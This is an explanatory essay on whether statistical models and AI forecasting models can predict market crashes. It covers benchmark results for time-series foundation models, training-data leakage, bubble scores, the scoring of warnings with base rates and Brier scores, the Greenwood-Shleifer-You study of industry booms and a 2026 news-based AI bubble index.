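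### Eighteen million forecasts of daily returns

Rahimikia and colleagues tested these models on the next-day returns of about 10,000 American shares from 2001 to 2023. They compared the models' squared errors with those from forecasting zero excess return every day (a return equal to the interest rate on safe assets). A negative $R^2$ means the model did worse than this zero forecast. They also built a portfolio that each day bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest.

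The table shows results when each forecast used 512 days of past returns. CatBoost, the main benchmark, combines many small decision trees.

| Model | $R^2$ against a zero forecast | Direction correct | Portfolio return per year, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| TimesFM, as released | −2.80% | 49.8% | −1.5% |
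| Chronos, released version trained further on returns | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.9% |
| Chronos, small version trained only on returns | −0.59% | 51.4% | 36.8% |

None of these models beat a forecast of zero on squared error. With only five days of history, the released version of Chronos was far worse, at −46.9 percent, probably because it extended recent moves that tend to reverse. The direction scores are hard to interpret because the test counts an unchanged price as a fall, and a rule that always predicted a fall might also score above 50 percent.

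The portfolio returns show that some models could rank shares, although a charge of 0.4 percent a day on every position turned all the main results negative. Ranking shares doesn't require foreseeing a crash, because the portfolio still makes money in a collapsing market if the shares it bought fall less than the ones it sold short. Many versions stayed profitable through the 2008 crisis.

In one experiment, they narrowed the range of Chronos from 15 times the average move to twice the average, so that it could no longer forecast a large fall. Its squared errors grew, but with the two longest histories the portfolio's return for the risk taken rose.

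Other tests also find little or no advantage over simple rules. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports small improvements over a random walk for large American technology companies, including Amazon and Meta, and these were statistically significant in only a minority of cases. It still recommends the pretrained models as practical defaults when data are scarce. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) cites work by Konat and Sarwas in which four such models failed to beat a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments. It also cites a study of 5,000 Chinese shares in which foundation models did no better than simple volatility forecasts.

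### Kronos, a model trained only on markets

Shi and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, trained Kronos on more than 12 billion records from 45 exchanges. Each record holds the opening, high, low and closing prices for an interval between one minute and one week, along with trading volume and turnover. Kronos turns each record into a token with a coarse part and a fine part, and forecasts the coarse part first. Like Chronos, it samples repeatedly to produce possible price paths.

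The training data stop in June 2024 and the tests start in July 2024, which is good practice. For price forecasts, Shi and colleagues report a rank correlation with actual prices 93 percent higher than that of the best general-purpose model, but that model's correlation was tiny. The smallest version of Kronos had a rank correlation of 0.025 for prices and 0.062 for returns, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It did better on volatility, explaining about a quarter of the variation, which fits the GARCH results. The comparison leaves out a random walk, whose flat forecast has no correlation to measure.

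For crash warnings, I would worry more about how they cleaned the data, although both of their steps are sensible for forecasting ordinary days. Their software first splits a series wherever the opening price differs from the previous close by more than 10 percent in one-minute data or 30 percent in daily data. This removes artefacts such as share splits, but it would also separate a real overnight collapse from the boom before it, so the network would never learn that one followed the other. The software then cuts off values more than five standard deviations from the average.

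Tests restricted to crashes are hard to find. Neither Rahimikia and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report a separate score for forecasting market crashes. Meyer and colleagues ran an experiment on the 2020 crash, but they did so to study a flaw in how forecasting models are tested.

### When the training data already contain the crash

A network can seem to forecast well because its training data overlap the test period. In the simplest case, the same series appears in both the training and test data. Meyer and colleagues checked whether 401 datasets had been used to train the 22 models and found that only 6 percent had never been used to train any of them.

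Less obviously, training on a different series from the same period can reveal what happened in the test period. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer on a mix of series that included seven share indexes, such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and continued to December 2020 for the other, through the crash and part of the recovery. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020, which neither had in its training data.

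Up to 1 May, the version with the 2020 data had an average error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the version without them. It was more accurate in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the year, their errors were almost identical. The 12 percent reduction in error is modest, but it came from only seven of the 484 training series. In an earlier experiment on public transport in Madrid, where nearly all the training series moved with the test series, the same kind of overlap cut the error by 43 percent.

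A claim that a pretrained network predicted a past crash can't be trusted until someone has checked where its training data end, both for the market in question and for every related market. A network trained on the DAX of March 2020, for example, has information that no investor had in February 2020. The poor results for the released versions of Chronos and TimesFM are more convincing because any overlap between their training data and 2001–2023 should have helped them.

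Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest training date of all the models compared, which for crashes means waiting for the next one. The alternative is to train a new network on data that stop before each past crash. Rahimikia and colleagues retrained their finance-only models every year in this way, but their experiments took about 50,000 hours on graphics processors.

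### A network that recognised tipping points

In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which kind of tipping point, if any, a system was approaching. To make the training data, they generated a very large number of random equations, slowly changed a parameter in each until the system tipped, and kept the data from before it tipped. They also included series with no tipping point. On simulated ecological and disease models outside the training set, the network generally gave better warnings than rising variance or autocorrelation.

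This was easier than forecasting a market. Bury and colleagues could simulate as many tipping points as they needed and knew the correct label for each. The systems approached their tipping points slowly. Near a tipping point, very different equations behave in a few standard ways, so what the network learns from one system can apply to another. Market crashes are rare and, if Guttal and colleagues are right, are not tipping points of this kind.

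Simulated data could still be useful in finance. When Rahimikia and colleagues added artificial series with no market content to a global set of share returns, the risk-adjusted portfolio return of a small TimesFM model roughly doubled, before costs. Adding real data about companies had a similar effect. The obvious next step is to train a network on simulated bubbles, though it would learn how crashes happen in the simulator, and similar early prices could still lead to crashes at different times, as in the two-rule market.

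### A bubble score that forecasts itself

Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, combine a transformer with the log-periodic curve and news coverage. They first calculate a daily bubble score for each share:

$$\text{score} = \epsilon \pm \alpha_1 H + \alpha_2 S$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the gap between the log price and the fitted curve, divided by the largest gap so far. $H$ is "hype", the fraction of news articles about a reference group of companies that cover this one, with a positive sign when the price is above the curve and a negative sign when it is below. $S$ measures how optimistic the news is, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. The transformer then uses prices, trading volume, valuation ratios, market volatility, hype and sentiment to forecast the score for each of the next five trading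 days.

The forecasts had a correlation of 0.625 with the actual scores, but those scores come from the formula. The network therefore learned to predict the formula's output, not crashes, and a share can get a high score and never fall. Hype and sentiment are also both inputs to the network and parts of the score it predicts.

The formula is also odd. In the original log-periodic model, a price that closely follows the accelerating curve is the sign of a bubble. In this formula, a price on the curve has a gap of zero, so only the news terms contribute to its score. A price 2 percent above the curve gets the maximum $\epsilon$ of 1 if no earlier gap was larger.

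Cao and colleagues also tested a trading rule on real-estate shares from November 2023 to December 2024. The rule was to buy when the forecast score was very low and sell short when it was very high. It returned an average of 34 percent a year, with a median of 21 percent. Their best-known case, the property broker Anywhere Real Estate, returned 86 percent a year on the most profitable of the five forecast horizons, but from just three trades. They identified each share's best horizon after the test, so a trader could not have known which one to use. The S&P 500 gained 27 percent a year over the same months, so the test provides no evidence about market crashes.

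Wang and Chen include this model among the tools they propose for judging AI shares, alongside estimates of future cash flow. They caution that sentiment measures can identify hype but not value. A more useful version would train on labels that record whether the price fell by a set amount within a set time, but it would then have very few crashes to learn from.

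## Score the warnings

A forecaster can make almost any crash warning look good afterwards by choosing what counts as a crash and how long to wait for one. For example, the 2009 gold forecast from Sornette's group was a success or a failure depending on those choices. A fair comparison between an autoregression and other models needs rules that everyone agrees on before the outcome is known.

### Fix the terms in advance

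The same steps work for a statistical model, a neural network or a newspaper columnist:

1. Define the crash, for example as a closing price at least 20 percent below the highest close of the past year.
2. Set a horizon, such as six months. A warning without an end date can never be wrong.
3. Choose the level at which the signal becomes a warning, and decide whether a signal that stays on for ten months counts as one warning or ten.
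4. Use only data that were available at the time, and record the warning where nobody can change it later, as Sornette's group did in the Financial Bubble Experiment.
5. Count the hits, the misses (crashes without a warning), the false alarms and the quiet periods.
6. Compare the record with the base rate, which is how often crashes happen whether or not there is a warning.

Forecasters tend not to count false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street indexes had "predicted nine out of the last five recessions" (quoted by the student investment club BSIC). Taken literally, that is a good record, and few crash signals match it. Five of the nine warnings were right, and a warning came before every recession.

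### Why a good signal is usually wrong

Suppose that one month in a hundred begins a crash. A signal gives a warning before 80 percent of the crashes, and also in 10 percent of the months when no crash follows. Over 1,000 months, the results would be:

| | Crash begins | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7.5 percent, are right. The signal detects crashes well, but there are so many ordinary months that false alarms in even a small share of them far outnumber the correct warnings.

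Improving the hit rate barely raises the share of warnings that are right. If the signal caught every crash, that share would be 9 percent. Cutting false alarms from 10 percent of ordinary months to 1 percent would raise it to 45 percent, even if the signal still missed two crashes in ten.

People use "false-alarm rate" for both the share of ordinary months with a warning (10 percent here) and the share of warnings that are wrong (92.5 percent). Forecast sellers will prefer to quote the first, lower figure. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a forecaster who never warns is right in 99 percent of months, compared with 90 percent for this signal.

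A warning still raises the chance of a crash from 1 percent to 7.5 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2 percent. A forecaster who reported those probabilities instead of just an alarm would be more useful, and would need a different kind of score.

### The Brier score

The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

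$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the crash came and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose that three forecasters cover the same ten months, one of which contains a crash:

| Forecaster | Forecast before the crash | Forecasts in the other nine months | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 10% | 10% every time | 0.090 |
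| Cautious | 40% | 5% every time | 0.038 |
| Dramatic | 90% | 90% twice, 0% seven times | 0.163 |

The dramatic forecaster gave the strongest warning of the crash but got the worst score, because the two confident false alarms each added 0.81 to the total before averaging. The cautious forecaster never gave a crash more than a 50% chance, but had less than half the error of the base-rate forecast.

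For very rare events, the raw score can mislead. With one crash in 100 months, a constant forecast of zero scores 0.0100 and a constant forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0099. These scores look almost perfect even though the forecasts are useless, so the improvement over the base-rate forecast matters more than the score itself.

### What leaving early costs

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose that a crash costs 30 percent, and that in other months shares earn 0.8 percent more than cash. After a warning that is right 7.5 percent of the time, holding shares for another month has an expected result of

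$$0.925 \times 0.8 - 0.075 \times 30 = -1.5 \text{ percent}$$

compared with cash. Selling for the month is therefore sensible, even though it will turn out to be a mistake about 12 times in 13. But if taxes and trading fees come to 2 percent for selling and buying back, the investor does better by ignoring the warning.

A warning is less useful if it comes long before the crash. An investor who sells at 100 gains nothing by avoiding a 40 percent crash if the price first rises to 167, because the crash only brings it back to 100. The PWY test's alarm for the Nasdaq in June 1995 came too early for an investor who sold then to gain from avoiding the crash.

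Professional investors who expect a crash also risk losing their clients before it comes. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, an article from a Shanghai business school, reports that the fund manager Julian Robertson correctly identified the technology bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before it burst. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2007, had large paper losses before he was proved right.

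Investors who sell on a warning and never buy back give up the most return. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles*, technology shares returned 14.1 percent a year over the past 29 years, against 10.0 percent for the American market. At those rates, $1 grew to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market. Even investors who bought technology shares at the worst time, in March 2000, would now be ahead of the market. A warning that month was right over two years but wrong over a quarter of a century, so the horizon matters as much to an investor as to someone scoring the warning.

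### Forty industries that doubled in price

The best evidence on how often booms end in crashes comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), which includes booms that did not crash. Greenwood, Shleifer and You searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had returned at least 100 percent over two years, both in total and relative to the market. They also required a return of at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

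They found 40 such run-ups. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent that began and ended within the next two years. By that definition, 21 of the 40 industries crashed.

| | Return in the next year | Return over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 industries that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 industries that didn't | +21% | +46% |
| All 40 | +7% | 0% |

The crash rate of 53 percent is far above the 14 percent chance of a crash within two years across all industries and months. The crash rate also rose with the size of the boom. After gains of at least 50 percent, 20 percent of industries crashed, and after gains of at least 150 percent, 80 percent did, though the last figure comes from only 15 cases.

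A rule fitted to one set of booms should be tested on another. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the search in other countries from 1987 to 2012 and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 crashed. Forecasting a 53 percent chance of a crash each time, based on the American figure, would have given a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting the base rate for those countries, 24 percent, would have given a worse score of 0.32. The American figure therefore improved forecasts on data that played no part in setting it, although many of the foreign booms overlapped in time with each other or with American ones.

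But the rule misses most crashes. The American data cover about 2,060 industry-periods of two years each, and at the base rate roughly 290 of them would contain a crash. Only 21 crashes followed a doubling in price. Industries often crash without having boomed first, for instance when the whole market falls.

### Fama's doubts and the crash odds

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and argues that returns after big price rises are not unusually low.

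The study supports him on average returns. In the two years after doubling, the industries on average matched the market. Losses in the 21 industries that crashed almost exactly offset gains in the other 19, so an autoregression for the average return would have shown almost nothing.

Yet crash risk had almost quadrupled. Both findings can hold because, as in the Blanchard and Watson bubble, the odds of a crash can rise without changing the mean forecast. This signal uses only past prices, so the findings also weaken the complaint that past prices are "garbage".

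Fama's position is harder to defend once other information comes in. Greenwood and colleagues compared the two groups at the moment when the price had doubled:

| Feature | Industries that crashed | Industries that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility ranking over the past year, in percentile points | +9 | −3 |
| Firms that had recently gone public or issued many new shares | 34% | 22% |
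| Part of the two-year gain that came in the second year, in percentage points | 123 of 172 | 91 of 141 |
| Extra return of newer firms, in percentage points | +5 | −2 |
| Market price divided by average earnings over ten years | 25 | 19 |
| Trading volume ranking, as a percentile | 67 | 70 |

Industries were more likely to crash if volatility was rising, companies were selling new shares, the price was accelerating, newer firms were rising fastest and the whole market was expensive. Several of these features also predicted returns, which is the evidence Fama asked for. Trading volume and sales growth didn't distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, and volume was high in both.

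With 11 features and 40 cases, some differences will appear by chance. After a correction that allows about a tenth of the findings to be false, six features still distinguished the two groups. But the cases are not independent, since eight of the 21 crashes come from two booms, in the late 1920s and the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues say that readers should take the evidence "with a grain of salt".

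They also found that in the industries that crashed, prices peaked six months after the doubling on average, after rising another 30 percent. Computer software and hardware both qualified in March 1999. Software rose another 59 percent over 11 months before it peaked, and hardware rose 113 percent over 17 months. They found it virtually impossible to profit from calling a bubble over a one-year horizon. Over two years, rules that combined the price rise with the other features beat staying invested, but an investor in 1950 wouldn't have known which features to choose.

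The result is hard to apply to a whole market because there are too few cases to estimate a crash rate. The US stock market has returned more than 100 percent in two years only three times since 1925.

### A bubble index from 170 years of The Economist

AI stocks now offer a test of such warnings, and nobody knows the outcome. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) announced a study by economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge that put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97 percent.

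*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a method that uses news articles instead of prices. A language model screened about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* and selected about 468,000 that discussed financial markets substantively. It scored each of these for signs of a bubble, such as talk of speculation. Three statistical models then turned the scores into probabilities.

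One of the three models gave 97 percent and the other two gave about 40 percent, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026), which adds that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash. A gap that wide reflects the choice of model more than it reflects AI. Still, the Russian news agency Sputnik reports in *Study: AI financial bubble probability as high as 97%* (2026) that all three readings are historically high, and that the model with the highest reading gave 92 percent at the dot-com peak.

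The researchers acknowledge false warnings, which they call "crying wolf". On average, press coverage implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but the actual frequency was 5.7 percent. Always forecasting 20 percent would have produced a Brier score of 0.074, worse than the 0.054 from always forecasting 5.7 percent. The researchers therefore look at whether the warnings are louder than usual, and one of them, Marco Grotteria, says they are.

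That correction seems sensible, but other research suggests the opposite. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, describes an analysis of more than 5,000 stock market crashes, which found that danger is usually overstated when everyone is worried about a bubble and that prices collapse when almost nobody is. Both studies found that warnings exaggerate, but they differ on whether an unusual number of warnings should make an investor more or less worried.

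The index's past accuracy is also unclear. The Chinese financial site CFi, in *AI stocks' bubble probability reached 97% in September* (2026), reports that the index gave the right signal in 74 percent of bubble periods. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish summary, describes the 74 percent as a share of comparisons. This second description sounds like a common measure of ranking, which is how often the index is higher in a bubble period than in a calm one. Guessing would score 50 percent on that measure.

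If 74 percent is a ranking score and the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives false alarms in 10 percent of calm periods would catch only a little more than a third of the bubbles. If the 74 percent is a hit rate, it means little without the number of false alarms.

The archive of articles ends in 2013 and the researchers extended the index to 2026, so the AI reading also depends on how well the extension matches the original. A language model that scores an article from early 1929 may have learned from its training data what happened that October. Unless the researchers prevented this, the index's results on past bubbles could be better than they would have been at the time, as with the network whose training data included the 2020 crash in other countries' shares.

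### The autumn of 2026

In mid-September 2026, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026) reported that the boom might be ending. The Nasdaq set a record the following month. On 5 November, it fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below that record according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Another drop on 4 December left it at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

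Whether this is a crash depends on the definition. The record was roughly 27,600, which gives these thresholds:

| Definition of a crash | Nasdaq level required | Met at the close on 4 December? |
|---|---|---|
| One-day fall of at least 5 percent | – | Yes, on 5 November |
| 10 percent below the record | 24,900 | Yes |
| 20 percent below the record | 22,100 | No |
| 40 percent below the record, as in the industry study | 16,600 | No |

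A supporter of the newspaper index could claim a hit under the first two definitions, and a critic could call it a false alarm so far under the others. The score depends just as much on the asset. By late November Nvidia's shares had fallen about 48 percent from their peak, according to CFi, so a warning about Nvidia alone would already have met the strictest definition. The explosive-growth tests would also score differently from one another because they flagged different companies.

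The 97 percent reading is for September, but the business school published it on 25 November, almost three weeks after the 5.5 percent fall, so investors couldn't have used it to avoid that fall. Scoring should start on the date when people could first read the forecast.

In *We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. According to CEIBS, the Bank of England issued one in October 2025, on the same day that Goldman Sachs published a report with a different conclusion. The Nasdaq was then at about 23,000. An investor who sold because of the Bank's warning missed a rise of 20 percent. On 4 December 2026 the index was still 5 percent above its level on the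 day of the warning, though that comparison excludes any interest the investor earned on the cash.

### Why one episode can't validate a method

A probability of a bubble can't be scored until someone says what a bubble should lead to. Suppose, for the sake of a test, that the three readings were forecasts of a 40 percent fall in the Nasdaq within two years of publication. The squared errors would be:

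| Forecast | If the crash comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 14%, the base rate for American industries | 0.74 | 0.02 |

A crash would make the 97 percent forecast look brilliant. But a columnist who predicts disaster every year with the same confidence would get the same score for that year. We could distinguish the two only by scoring their forecasts for other years.

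One episode can also provide much stronger evidence against a very confident forecast than for it. A crash is 2.4 times as likely under a forecast of 97 percent as under one of 40 percent, so it would favour the more pessimistic model only modestly. If no crash came, the odds would shift by 20 to 1 against that model.

Counting each AI stock separately wouldn't help either, since they tend to fall together. With a base rate of 14 percent, a single warning from a worthless signal has a one in seven chance of being right. The chance that at least three out of five are right is about 1 in 45, so that record would be fairly convincing evidence that a signal works, but only if the five warnings concerned separate booms, and booms as large as this one may be decades apart.
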